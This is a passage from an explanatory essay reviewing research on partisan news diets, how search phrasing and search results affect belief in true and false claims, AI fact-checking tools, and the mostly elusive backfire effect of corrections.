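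The bottom row covers much more than choices among search results, because it includes sites that people reached by typing an address or following a link on social media. The gap in that row is still smaller than talk of echo chambers might suggest. *The New York Times* scores −0.26 on this scale and Fox News 0.61, and even the largest gap in the table is less than a quarter of the distance between them. However, averages can conceal a few people with extreme news diets. In 2020, 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites.

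### Why surveys and tracking data disagree

Surveys and laboratory experiments tend to suggest stronger selective exposure, the preference for sources that match one's views, than tracking of people's behaviour does. Reason, a US magazine, describes a review by the political scientists Guess, Lyons, Nyhan and Reifler. The review found that people preferred political information that matched their views in experiments and reported one-sided media diets, but records of their behaviour showed that heavily partisan outlets did not reach most Americans.

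Part of the difference arises because people misreport what they read and watch. Mangold et al. (2024) give the limited accuracy of self-reports as a reason to record browsing directly. These errors may not all exaggerate partisanship. In surveys, education is not correlated with preferring to watch cable news often. But in the viewing records of Muise and colleagues, more than a quarter of Americans with postgraduate degrees were segregated through television, compared with about 11% of those with no more than a high-school diploma.

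Experiments and browsing records also measure different things. In an experiment, a participant typically has to choose between political articles, so her choice shows which she prefers. At home she can skip the news and watch football instead. Of the roughly 140,000 Americans in a 2018 browsing panel, 41% opened no news pages at all. Such people may have strong preferences about political news that their browsing doesn't show.

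Tracking studies can disagree with each other for similar reasons. According to the review that *Reason* describes, well-known shows on Fox News and MSNBC draw at most 2 to 3 million viewers, a small share of a country of more than 300 million. Broockman and Kalla's 15% comes to tens of millions of people because they added up everything each person watched in a month.

Records of behaviour have gaps too. Some television data cover a household without identifying who was watching, the browser studies here cover only computers, and scoring a whole website gives its sports pages and editorials the same score. Researchers have begun to study platforms together. Yang and González-Bailón (2025), in *More platforms, less attention to news?*, track news exposure across television, the web and YouTube. Amieur, Chouaki and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of News Exposure and Consumption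 On and Off Facebook*, compare news on Facebook with news elsewhere.

Monthly averages may also miss the times when reading opposing sources matters most. PoliSciData's *Partisans Skip or Switch News When Coverage Turns Negative* summarises a study that tracked the browsing of 2,462 Americans for nine months. If people stop reading news for a week when their own party is in trouble, their reading can look balanced over the year even though they have missed much of the unwelcome news.

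People may also keep avoiding opposing sources because they undervalue what they have rarely read, as Chen and Yang suspected in Beijing. Research co-written by the political scientist Ali Kagalwala found that Americans are hostile to the other party's news outlets but rarely visit them. In three survey experiments, reading neutral or non-political stories from such outlets reduced the hostility.

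### Choosing between two biased experts

We can't tell from any of this whether people who avoid the other side are making a mistake, because nobody knows how informative each outlet would have been for each reader. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) removed this uncertainty in an online experiment with 201 Americans, reported in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Latin for "hear the other side").

Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten, knowing that either six or eight of the balls were blue. Before guessing, they could consult one of two experts. The blue expert sometimes knew the colour and reported it truthfully, and otherwise said "blue". The red expert did the same but said "red" when she didn't know. Participants knew how often each expert was informed, and a correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned them $1.

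Someone who already expects the ball to be blue should usually consult the blue expert. She says "red" only when she knows the ball is red. She misleads only when the ball is red and she doesn't know it, which is rare if most balls are blue. The red expert misleads when the ball is blue and she doesn't know it, which happens more often unless she is much better informed than the blue expert.

The same reasoning applies to a reader who has time for only one source and expects that a speed limit has cut accidents. She would learn more from a road-safety charity that admits the limit failed than from an equally well-informed motoring club that says the same, because the club routinely says so.

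The table gives the accuracy a participant could expect from using each expert perfectly. Its last column compares participants' actual accuracy with what they would have scored by always guessing blue, and gives the best possible gain in brackets.

| Blue balls | Chance each expert knows | Accuracy with blue expert | Accuracy with red expert | Chose blue expert | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
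| 6 of 10 | Both 50% | 80% | 70% | 66% | 6.6 (16.8) |
| 8 of 10 | Both 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 1.1 (8.7) |
| 6 of 10 | Blue 30%, red 70% | 72% | 82% | 24% | 14.8 (28.4) |
| 8 of 10 | Blue 30%, red 70% | 86% | 80% | 24% | −3.4 (7.7) |

Most participants chose well in the first three rows. In the last, about three-quarters consulted the better-informed red expert, who was useless to them. With eight blue balls, her saying "red" raises the chance of a red ball from 20% to only 45%, so the best guess is still blue. Participants often followed her anyway and did worse than if they had ignored all advice. Had they made perfect use of the advice they chose, they would have gained 1.7 points over ignoring it. They fell 11.1 points short of the best possible result, 6.0 because of their choice of expert and 5.1 because they used the advice poorly.

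They seem to have followed the simple rule of asking whoever knows more, and to have paid little attention to how likely blue was in the first place. This is quite different from wanting agreement. It also means that advice to hear the other side can make a person less accurate if she can consult only one source. If she had time to consult both experts, she would not face this dilemma, as Blackwell's result implies.

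People have no loyalty to coloured balls, so the experiment can't rule out that they favour agreement for its own sake in politics. The task was also hard to follow. Only 94 participants answered all three comprehension questions correctly, though those 94 showed the same pattern in their choices of expert. The experiment's main lesson for the tracking studies is that a preference for like-minded sources isn't enough to establish bias. When the two experts were equally well informed, the like-minded one was the better choice, and two-thirds or more of participants preferred that expert.

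### People who read widely also read more unreliable news

People who read both sides do not necessarily avoid misinformation. In *The puzzle of misinformation*, Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón (2023) found that people in the 2018 browsing panel of about 140,000 Americans who visited unreliable news sites also read more news from reliable sites, and from a wider political range of sources.

Zhou and colleagues identified unreliable sites using earlier research and ratings by NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. They measured the diversity of a person's news as the average political distance between all pairs of news pages she visited in a month. The number of news pages a person read was the best predictor of how many unreliable pages she visited. Among people who read the same amount of news, those with more diverse diets visited more unreliable pages. This held for both liberals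 and conservatives. When a person's reading became more diverse from one month to the next, her visits to unreliable sites also tended to rise.

Because the comparison is within individuals, fixed differences such as education or personality are less likely to explain the result. A burst of interest in politics could still lead someone both to read more diverse sources and to visit more unreliable sites. A simpler explanation may be the way diversity is measured. If the measure includes unreliable sites, and these tend to lie towards the ends of the political scale, visiting one will make a mostly mainstream news diet look more diverse.

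This would also help reconcile the finding with Robertson and colleagues' result that strong partisans with more one-sided browsing tended to visit more unreliable news. If a Republican who reads mainstream papers adds a far-right site, the average slant of her reading moves to the right and its range widens. She would count as more partisan in Robertson and colleagues' study and more diverse in the other.

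Zhou and colleagues call such readers "better informed", meaning that they read more reliable news from more varied sources. The researchers did not test what anyone knew or believed. About 79% of the panel visited no unreliable page all year, but many of those people read no news at all, so they missed true stories as well as false ones. Someone who reads 200 news pages, four of them unreliable, sees more misinformation than someone who reads ten pages, one of them unreliable, but it makes up 2% of her reading instead of 10%. Her beliefs could easily be more accurate, depending on whether she believed the four pages and what she learned from the other 196.

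## What people find when they search to check a claim

Someone who types a doubtful claim into a search engine is trying to check it, unlike the Beijing students who ignored foreign news or the Americans who watch only one side's channels. Whether she ends up closer to the truth depends on her search terms, the pages the search returns and how she interprets them.

### How people choose a search phrase

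Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, used 21 studies with 9,906 participants to examine how the phrases people search for affect what they believe. In the first study, they asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and the future of crime rates, and what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each phrase leaned.

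Most search phrases were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. But the phrases tended to lean towards what the person already believed, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Even then, prior belief accounted for only about 12% of the variation in phrases.

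Only 8% of the second group said they had chosen their phrase to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result. People can therefore type a narrow query without wanting to be proved right. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her heart may find it natural to ask about coffee and heart disease.

### What a narrow query does to beliefs

To isolate the effect of search results, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their own opinions. On all six topics, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their phrases, from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The wording alone did not produce this difference, since opinions did not differ among 251 other people who saw identical results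 under different search phrases.

Search results can also affect what people do. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

Chatbots can have the same effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, to one of two opposite queries. The answers mentioned the other side, so the one on caffeine's benefits also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People's opinions still leaned towards the query behind the answer they read. On petrol prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation. A later system, Microsoft's Bing with GPT-4, sometimes widened a query by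 itself, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but not consistently. The effect appeared again when people used Bing to search about caffeine.

These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because they forced everyone to use a narrow phrase. In a more natural test, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote their own search phrase. Half then searched with that phrase, and the other half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own phrase, people whose beliefs differed by one point before the search differed by 0.64 points afterwards, on average, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the broad phrase. The direction of people's own phrases accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so most of the persistence in their beliefs had other causes.

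### Broader searches and broader answers

Searching a second time did not weaken the correlation between people's initial and final beliefs. Leung and Urminsky had half of 130 participants search again for information about caffeine. Final beliefs correlated with initial ones at 0.73 in that group and at 0.58 in the group that searched once. The study was too small to establish that the second search strengthened the correlation, or to rule out that it weakened it slightly.

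Asking participants to consider the opposite worked better. They had to imagine how their beliefs might have differed if they had searched with the opposite phrase. The benefits group and the risks group were 0.87 points apart on a seven-point scale when they did this before searching, compared with 1.67 points when they did it after searching and giving their opinions.

Leung and Urminsky then tested changing the technology instead of users' behaviour. They built a search engine that could secretly replace a person's results with a broader set, and asked people to find out how thinking abilities change with age. Among the 770 participants, beliefs about ageing were more positive after a mixture of favourable and unfavourable results than after results for the person's own search phrase (3.88 versus 3.28). In a similar study with 793 people, a chatbot instructed to give several perspectives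 produced more positive beliefs than one instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer (3.98 versus 3.40). Participants rated the broad and narrow versions as about equally useful and relevant.

These results all concern belief change. Leung and Urminsky did not compare anyone's beliefs with correct answers, and for several topics they could not have. Whether nuclear energy is good is partly a question of values, and nobody yet knew what petrol would cost in the future. There is plenty of research on ageing and thinking, but the experiments don't establish whether 3.9 is closer than 3.3 to what that research has found.

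Broader results would also lead some people away from correct beliefs. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that a broader search about Barack Obama's birthplace, for example, would dilute misinformation for some users but introduce it to others. Always showing both sides of that question would create false balance.

### Checking fresh news stories

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) compared participants' judgments of news articles with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. On each day of their experiments, they took the most popular new article from each of five groups of American news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. They sent the articles to participants, usually within two days of publication, and to a panel of fact-checkers. The panel's most common verdict determined whether an article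 counted as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

Study 1 recruited 3,006 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to look for evidence from another source before judging each article. The rest judged the articles without this instruction. Searching raised the share of false articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to about 36%, a relative increase of 19%.

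In study 2, people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false or misleading". Study 3 repeated this with the same articles three to five months after publication, and study 4 used articles about COVID-19. In study 5, which again had separate groups, a browser extension recorded the Google results that people saw.

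The table gives the effect of searching in percentage points. The last column gives the resulting change in discernment.

| Study | Comparison | True articles rated true | False articles rated true | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +7.2 | +5.7 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | +2.1 | +7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | Same people, months after publication | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.9 |
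| 4 | Same people, COVID-19 articles | +3.0 | +6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google only | +15.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more willing to believe false articles in all five studies. In studies 1 and 5, it raised belief in true articles slightly more, so discernment improved a little. Judging by the published p-values, the margin of error on that improvement is roughly 6 points in study 1 and up to 11 in study 5, so neither improvement is distinguishable from zero. The results of studies 2 to 4 look worse, but nobody in those studies judged an article twice without searching in between, so some of the changes in judgement may have come from reconsidering the article rather than from searching.

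Searching therefore seems to have made people more likely to believe both true and false articles, without making them much better or worse at telling the two apart. Whether that helps depends on what people check. If 90 of every 100 articles they check are true, the effects in study 1 would lead them to believe 6.5 more true articles and 0.6 more false ones. But people probably search mostly to check stories they doubt, and more of those are likely to be false.

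In study 5, searching raised belief in true articles by 23 points if they came from low-quality sites and by 9 points if they came from mainstream ones. People who had not searched already believed most of the true mainstream articles, so belief in those had less room to rise.

*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, reports that searching raised belief in true news by 7.1 points and in false news by 5.9. Its design and numbers are so close to those of study 1 that the two papers probably describe the same participants, so it would be unwise to count it as a replication. It also reports that searching had no effect on how often people called false articles false. The additional people who believed false articles seem to have come mainly from those who would otherwise have said they couldn't tell.

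### Data voids

The recorded Google results may explain why people came away more convinced. Aslett and colleagues counted a site as unreliable if NewsGuard rated it below 60 out of 100. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site among their results, compared with 15% for true articles.

The rise in false belief occurred mainly among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable. Those who saw only highly rated news sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. This doesn't prove that unreliable results caused the false beliefs, because people were randomly assigned to search but chose their own search terms. Someone who was already half convinced might have copied the article's words into the search and got worse results because of it, but would have believed the article whatever the results.

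Unreliable sites turned up for 38% of searches about false articles and 15% of searches about true ones, so seeing one has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the article being false. A reader who starts from even odds and recognises the site as unreliable should become 72% confident that the article is false, but to a reader who doesn't recognise it, the same page looks like confirmation. Low-quality outlets also often reuse one another's stories, so several matching results may not be independent.

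Aslett and colleagues attribute the poor results to data voids. Publishers of false stories tend to use distinctive phrases that reliable outlets avoid, so searching for one of those phrases returns mostly pages from those publishers and their imitators. Fact-checks may take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories never receive one.

About 9% of searches consisted of an article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap exists because searching for a headline returns the article itself, but the figures were still 57% and 18% with the original article excluded.

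One article in study 5 claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Among people checking it, 63% of searches that included "engineered famine" returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. This is only one article, chosen because it illustrates the effect well. People rarely copied a headline exactly, so such searches account for only about a quarter of all those that returned unreliable results. Persuading people not to paste headlines would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

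Copying part of a headline into a search may matter as well. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 searches about false articles from study 5. People who ended up believing an article used more words from its headline in their searches than people who rejected it, and kept doing so when they searched again. Those who rejected the article made slightly more searches, 1.8 on average against 1.5, and saw slightly better-rated sites.

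Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to turn these patterns into advice. They gave 200 Americans a newly published misleading article and a search engine, and showed most of them one of four tips. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Among people given no tip, 60% identified the article as misleading, compared with 51% of those advised to make several searches and 78% of those advised to read all the results before writing a query. Each group had about 40 people and these differences weren't tested for significance, so the 78% is at most a reason for a larger trial. Everyone in this experiment searched, so it can't test the original finding that searching raises false belief.

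Advising people to search repeatedly helped no more here than the second search did in the caffeine study. People who search several times may judge claims well more because they are careful than because of the extra searches.

### Searches that corrected false beliefs

According to a false claim in Japan, more than 20% of people on welfare are Zainichi Koreans, long-term residents whose families came from Korea under Japanese colonial rule. The true figure is about 1.7%. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked one group to search until they were confident whether this claim was true, and a control group to search for information on a claim about online shopping. Everyone had to search for at least five minutes. Afterwards, 37.9% of the control group believed the welfare claim, compared with 25.6% of those who had looked it up.

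Checking reduced belief most among the people most inclined to believe the claim. Among those with colder feelings towards South Korea, belief was 50% in the control group and 26% in the group that checked. Among those with warmer feelings, it was about a quarter in both groups. A second experiment with 2,189 people found a smaller average reduction of 6.9 points. Kobayashi and colleagues told some participants to look for information they agreed with, and belief fell by 14.7 points in that group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people find whatever they want to find.

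Searching made people's beliefs about welfare more accurate, but it also made them feel slightly colder towards Zainichi Koreans, probably because they came across so many hostile pages. Since the experiments tested only one false claim, they can't show whether searching made people better at telling true claims from false ones.

In Switzerland, Kessler and Humprecht (2023, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*) showed about 105 people a misleading video on COVID-19 vaccines, then let them search for as long as they liked while an eye tracker recorded what they read. Participants' attitudes to vaccination became more positive after the search. No group watched a video without searching, so the video's influence may have been wearing off anyway. Attitudes are also only an indirect sign of whether beliefs are accurate.

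In the Swiss search records, slanted queries about vaccination did not lead people mostly to slanted pages. Of the 159 searches that mentioned vaccination, about 41% leaned against it and 5% leaned in favour. Of the web pages people opened, 19% were favourable to vaccination, 10% were unfavourable, and most of the rest were neutral.

### Why the results differ

The Japanese claim was a simple statistic that anyone could compare with official figures, and people had been arguing about it for years, so reliable pages addressed it directly. Many of the articles in the American experiments were misleading without being plainly false. A search may well confirm the true statements in such an article without correcting the misleading impression it gives.

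The fact-checkers often disagreed about those articles. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Aslett and colleagues found that searching had a weaker effect on articles that fact-checkers more widely agreed were false. When they kept only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their rating, the rise in false belief was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Some participants marked as misinformed may have held a defensible view of an article whose accuracy was in doubt.

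The studies also differed in how much people searched. The Swiss participants spent an average of 17 minutes and made nearly six searches each, and the Japanese had to search for at least five minutes. The Americans in study 5 typically made one or two searches, and those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline as their search. Study 5 lost 62% of the people assigned to search, compared with 20% of the others, apparently because the browser extension was awkward to use. The remaining searchers resembled the other group in age, education and similar characteristics, but they could have differed in patience.

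Aslett and colleagues told people who found no trustworthy evidence to use "any source, even one you don't trust". This instruction probably doesn't explain the effects, because an additional experiment with different wording produced similar ones.

In study 3, searching raised false belief almost as much several months after an article was published as in the first two days, even though fact-checkers had had more time to respond. Some data voids do seem to disappear eventually. More than two years after study 5, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write new searches about that study's false articles. The sites returned had an average NewsGuard score of about 95, compared with 83 to 87 in the original searches.

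The subject and the effort people put in probably matter more, but none of these experiments varied both, so their contributions can't be separated.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers usually judge an unfamiliar website by leaving the page to find out what others say about it, rather than by studying it closely. This method is called lateral reading. Schools and universities now teach it, often as part of longer courses on judging online information.

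People in the American experiments were told to search for evidence about a claim. Lateral readers also check who is making the claim. Searching for an outlet's name doesn't involve the wording of its latest story, so it should be less likely to lead to a data void.

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier trials and report that explicit teaching makes students use lateral reading more and judge sources more accurately. However, many students still rely on weak signs of credibility after the lessons, and the benefits of teaching information literacy tend to fade without reinforcement.

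Indirect evidence also suggests that knowing the source helps. In their companion paper, Aslett and colleagues showed people the same recent articles with and without the publisher's identity. Revealing a low-quality publisher reduced belief in its articles by 6 to 7 points. Revealing a mainstream one raised belief by about 4 points, but only when people could read the whole article. Showing people the full text instead of just the headline and opening raised the share of correct judgements by 6 to 9 points. These gains came from the publisher's identity and the full text, both of which a reader can get before searching for anything else.

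### Letting an AI system do the search

Churina and colleagues compared people's own searches with an AI fact-checking tool in an experiment with 961 Americans. One group read the tool's verdict on each claim and the sources supporting it. A second group used the tool to explore the evidence step by step and reached their own verdicts. A third searched on their own, using any websites or tools they liked, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged five new claims without help.

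| | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict with sources | 84% | 61% |
| AI-guided exploration | 84% | 59% |
| Own search | 73% | 77% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% |

People who searched for themselves were 14 points more accurate immediately afterwards than people who read unrelated news. One might have expected the opposite from the American experiments with new false articles. But fact-checkers had already assessed most of the claims, so a search could turn up a verdict for many of them. The AI tool also looked up existing fact-checks, which helps explain its large immediate advantage.

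Ten days later, the AI tool's users had lost most of that advantage, even on claims they had already checked with it. Among those who returned, accuracy on these claims fell from about 85% to 58%. On new claims, they did no better than people who had only read unrelated news.

The lasting benefit of searching for oneself is much less certain. Churina and colleagues recruited the group that searched for themselves later, rather than randomly assigning people to it alongside the other groups. Only 46% of its members came back after ten days, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. A 16-point gain on unfamiliar claims is also surprisingly large for one short session without any teaching.

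None of these experiments tested AI search on a false story published the same day, when a data void would be most likely. Results from Google may be a poor guide to how AI search would perform, since it can draw on quite different sites. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit using 11,000 real queries, found that the 100 sites one GPT-based search system cited most overlapped with Google's by only about a quarter.

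## How people respond to facts against their views

Finding a reliable page helps a reader only if she believes it. When people read facts that contradict their views, their beliefs usually become more accurate, though the change is often small or short-lived. For much of the 2010s, many journalists and researchers thought that corrections often strengthen false beliefs, but most later experiments have found no sign of this backfire effect.

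### The death penalty experiment

The idea that contrary evidence entrenches people's views owes much to *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), which reports the death penalty experiment that Jern and colleagues later reinterpreted. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers chose 48 with strong and consistent views, 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies with opposite findings on whether the death penalty deters murder. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

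For each study, students first saw only the result. They then read about its methods, what critics had said and how the study's authors had replied. At both stages they rated, from −8 to 8, how far they had moved for or against the death penalty. The averages below come from a later critique by Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

| Reported change in support for the death penalty | Supporters | Opponents |
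|---|---|---|
| Result only, study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only, study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details, study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Full details, study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Full details, both studies together | +1.5 | −1.7 |

After seeing only the results, students in both groups said they had moved towards each study's finding. They diverged only after reading the methods and criticisms, which gave them reasons to dismiss the study they disliked. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted than the other by 3.1 points, while opponents rated the other as better conducted by 1.8. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning people readily accept welcome evidence and look for faults in unwelcome evidence.

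Asking people how much their attitudes have changed is a poor way to measure the change. Someone who has just spent several minutes criticising a study that contradicts her view may feel more convinced and say so, even if her attitude hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation when they asked people to report their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after reading has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation is real but infrequent, and that some apparent cases are people with no firm view forming one.

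The experiment also had no comparison group. All 48 students read one study from each side, so Lord and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking and writing about the death penalty.

Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But these 118 were part of a larger experiment, in which 686 people each read two randomly assigned studies that found a deterrent effect, found none or were inconclusive. Comparing the groups showed that neither supporters nor opponents moved in the opposite direction to the evidence. According to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several published figures, each study finding no deterrence lowered supporters' support for the death penalty by 0.33 points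 on a seven-point scale. The other effects were all below 0.1 points and indistinguishable from zero.

Factual beliefs changed more than attitudes. Among people without extreme views on the death penalty, each study shifted belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point in the direction of its finding. Support for the death penalty shifted by about half that or less.

### The corrections that backfired

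The political scientists Nyhan and Reifler named the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Earlier researchers had simply told participants the facts, but newspaper readers more often come across a fact within a story, after a politician has contradicted it. Nyhan and Reifler therefore wrote mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and added a paragraph correcting it to some copies. Their participants were students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, 130 in autumn 2005 and 197 in spring 2006.

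The first article quoted President George W. Bush on the danger that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described a CIA report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003. A later article quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, and its correction gave figures showing that revenue had fallen. In both cases, conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe the false claim than those who did not.

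| Share agreeing with the false claim | Conservatives, no correction | Conservatives, correction | Others, no correction | Others, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | 32% | 64% | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 36% | 67% | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler's explanation is that people silently argue against an unwelcome fact and think of so many reasons for their old belief that they end up surer of it. Distrust of the press doesn't seem to explain the results, because in 2006 they randomly attributed the articles to *The New York Times* or Fox News, and the source made no difference.

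Their other tests produced no backfire among conservatives or liberals as a whole. When they repeated the Iraq experiment in 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. In another test, a news article corrected a claim by Democratic politicians that Bush had banned stem cell research. Centrists and conservatives accepted the correction, while liberals' beliefs hardly changed. A fifth experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, produced no notable results.

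The first result is also based on only 33 conservative participants. If about half of them read the correction, the margin of error on the 32-point rise is about 32 points.

The wording may also have contributed to the backfire. In 2005, Nyhan and Reifler asked participants whether Iraq had the weapons but Saddam "was able to hide or destroy" them just before American troops arrived. The correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical stockpiles, which a sympathetic reader could take as partial support for that claim. Nyhan and Reifler removed both passages in 2006, when the backfire disappeared. They suggest other reasons, including that the Bush administration had by then stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war.

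Nyhan and Reifler concluded only that corrections "can sometimes" increase false beliefs, but journalists made much stronger claims. ABC News, for example, said that people either ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

### Looking for backfire on a larger scale

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016; journal version 2019), Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected misleading statements by American politicians of both parties on 52 issues, many of them chosen because they were politically divisive. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved factual beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

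In an earlier draft, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people, Wood and Porter did report one backfire. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2016), it again concerned Iraqi weapons, and it disappeared when they used a simpler correction.

Guess and Coppock also looked for backfire in attitudes. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, they began surveying a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about gun control. One group saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. A second group saw graphs showing the reverse, and a third saw no study. Support for stricter laws was 72% in the first group, 62% in the second and 69% in the third.

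Guess and Coppock found only one hint of a backfire, among people who considered gun control unimportant, although the theory predicts it among those who care most. The result was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Another of their experiments, with 1,169 participants, tested videos for and against raising the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour. The table gives the corrected effects on support for a rise, measured on a seven-point scale.

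| Initial view of a rise | Effect of videos in favour | Effect of videos against |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +0.77 | −0.13 |
| Moderate | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| In favour | +0.35 | −0.48 |

All three groups moved in the direction of the videos, although the −0.13 is indistinguishable from zero. Opponents responded most to the videos in favour, which is the opposite of what biased assimilation would suggest. This may be partly because supporters who saw no videos already averaged 6.3 out of 7, so supporters had little room to rise.

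These averages can't rule out that the evidence backfired for a few people. Guess and Coppock point out that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, so researchers can detect backfire only if it is common enough to shift a group's average.

### Unreliable answers

Random changes of mind can look like backfire. Someone with no firm view on the false claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat might rate it 3 out of 10 for accuracy today and 6 in three weeks, whatever she reads in between. If she reads a correction in that time, a researcher who compares her two answers will think the correction made her belief less accurate.

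Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people (*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, 2022). Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, and some of them read a short correction after each. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a typical claim rose by at least two points for 13% of people who had read a correction and 24% of those who had not. The figures in the second experiment were about 14% and 25%, though the published text appears to swap them. Such rises were not significantly more common with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims.

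Apparent backfire was most common on claims about which uncorrected people gave the least consistent answers. The correlation between this consistency and the rate of apparent backfire was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. People were no more likely to backfire on claims they considered important. Swire-Thompson and two colleagues had earlier reviewed 31 studies and found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which made up only half of all measures.

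Unreliable answers can't fully explain the difference Nyhan and Reifler found between randomly assigned groups, because random variation in answers doesn't systematically raise one group's average above another's. But it makes large chance differences more likely, especially when a few dozen people answer a single question.

### Moving in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has built a more general theory from the absence of backfire. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments and concluded that political information moves people in the direction of the evidence, but only slightly. The effect is about the same size whatever people believed beforehand, and at least some of it lasts. Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, adds replications and reanalyses of other experiments.

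When two groups shift their beliefs in the same direction, both can become more accurate without moving much closer together. Suppose a claim is true, one group gives it a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and both read evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, they move to 86% and 27%. The gap between them narrows only from 60 points to 58, but their average Brier score, where lower is better, improves from 0.34 to 0.27.

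Willingness to follow evidence protects people from backfire, but it can also make them all less accurate if the evidence is bad. Guess and Coppock invented their gun study and showed opposite versions of it to different groups, and people moved towards whichever version they saw.

Defenders of the older view reply that such experiments fail to provoke people. They argue that backfire requires a deeply held belief and an argument that makes the person angry, and that a graph about gun laws may involve neither. Velez and Liu (2024) tested this objection in five experiments, reported in *Confronting Core Issues*. They asked people which political issues mattered most to them, and had the early large language model GPT-3 and its successor write arguments about those issues.

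In Velez and Liu's experiments, short arguments for and against a position did not make people's attitudes more extreme, and neither did longer, civil arguments against their position. Some of these arguments made people slightly more moderate. Harsh, insulting attacks did make attitudes more extreme, and in the last experiment, which compared civil and harsh arguments directly, only the harsh ones did so.

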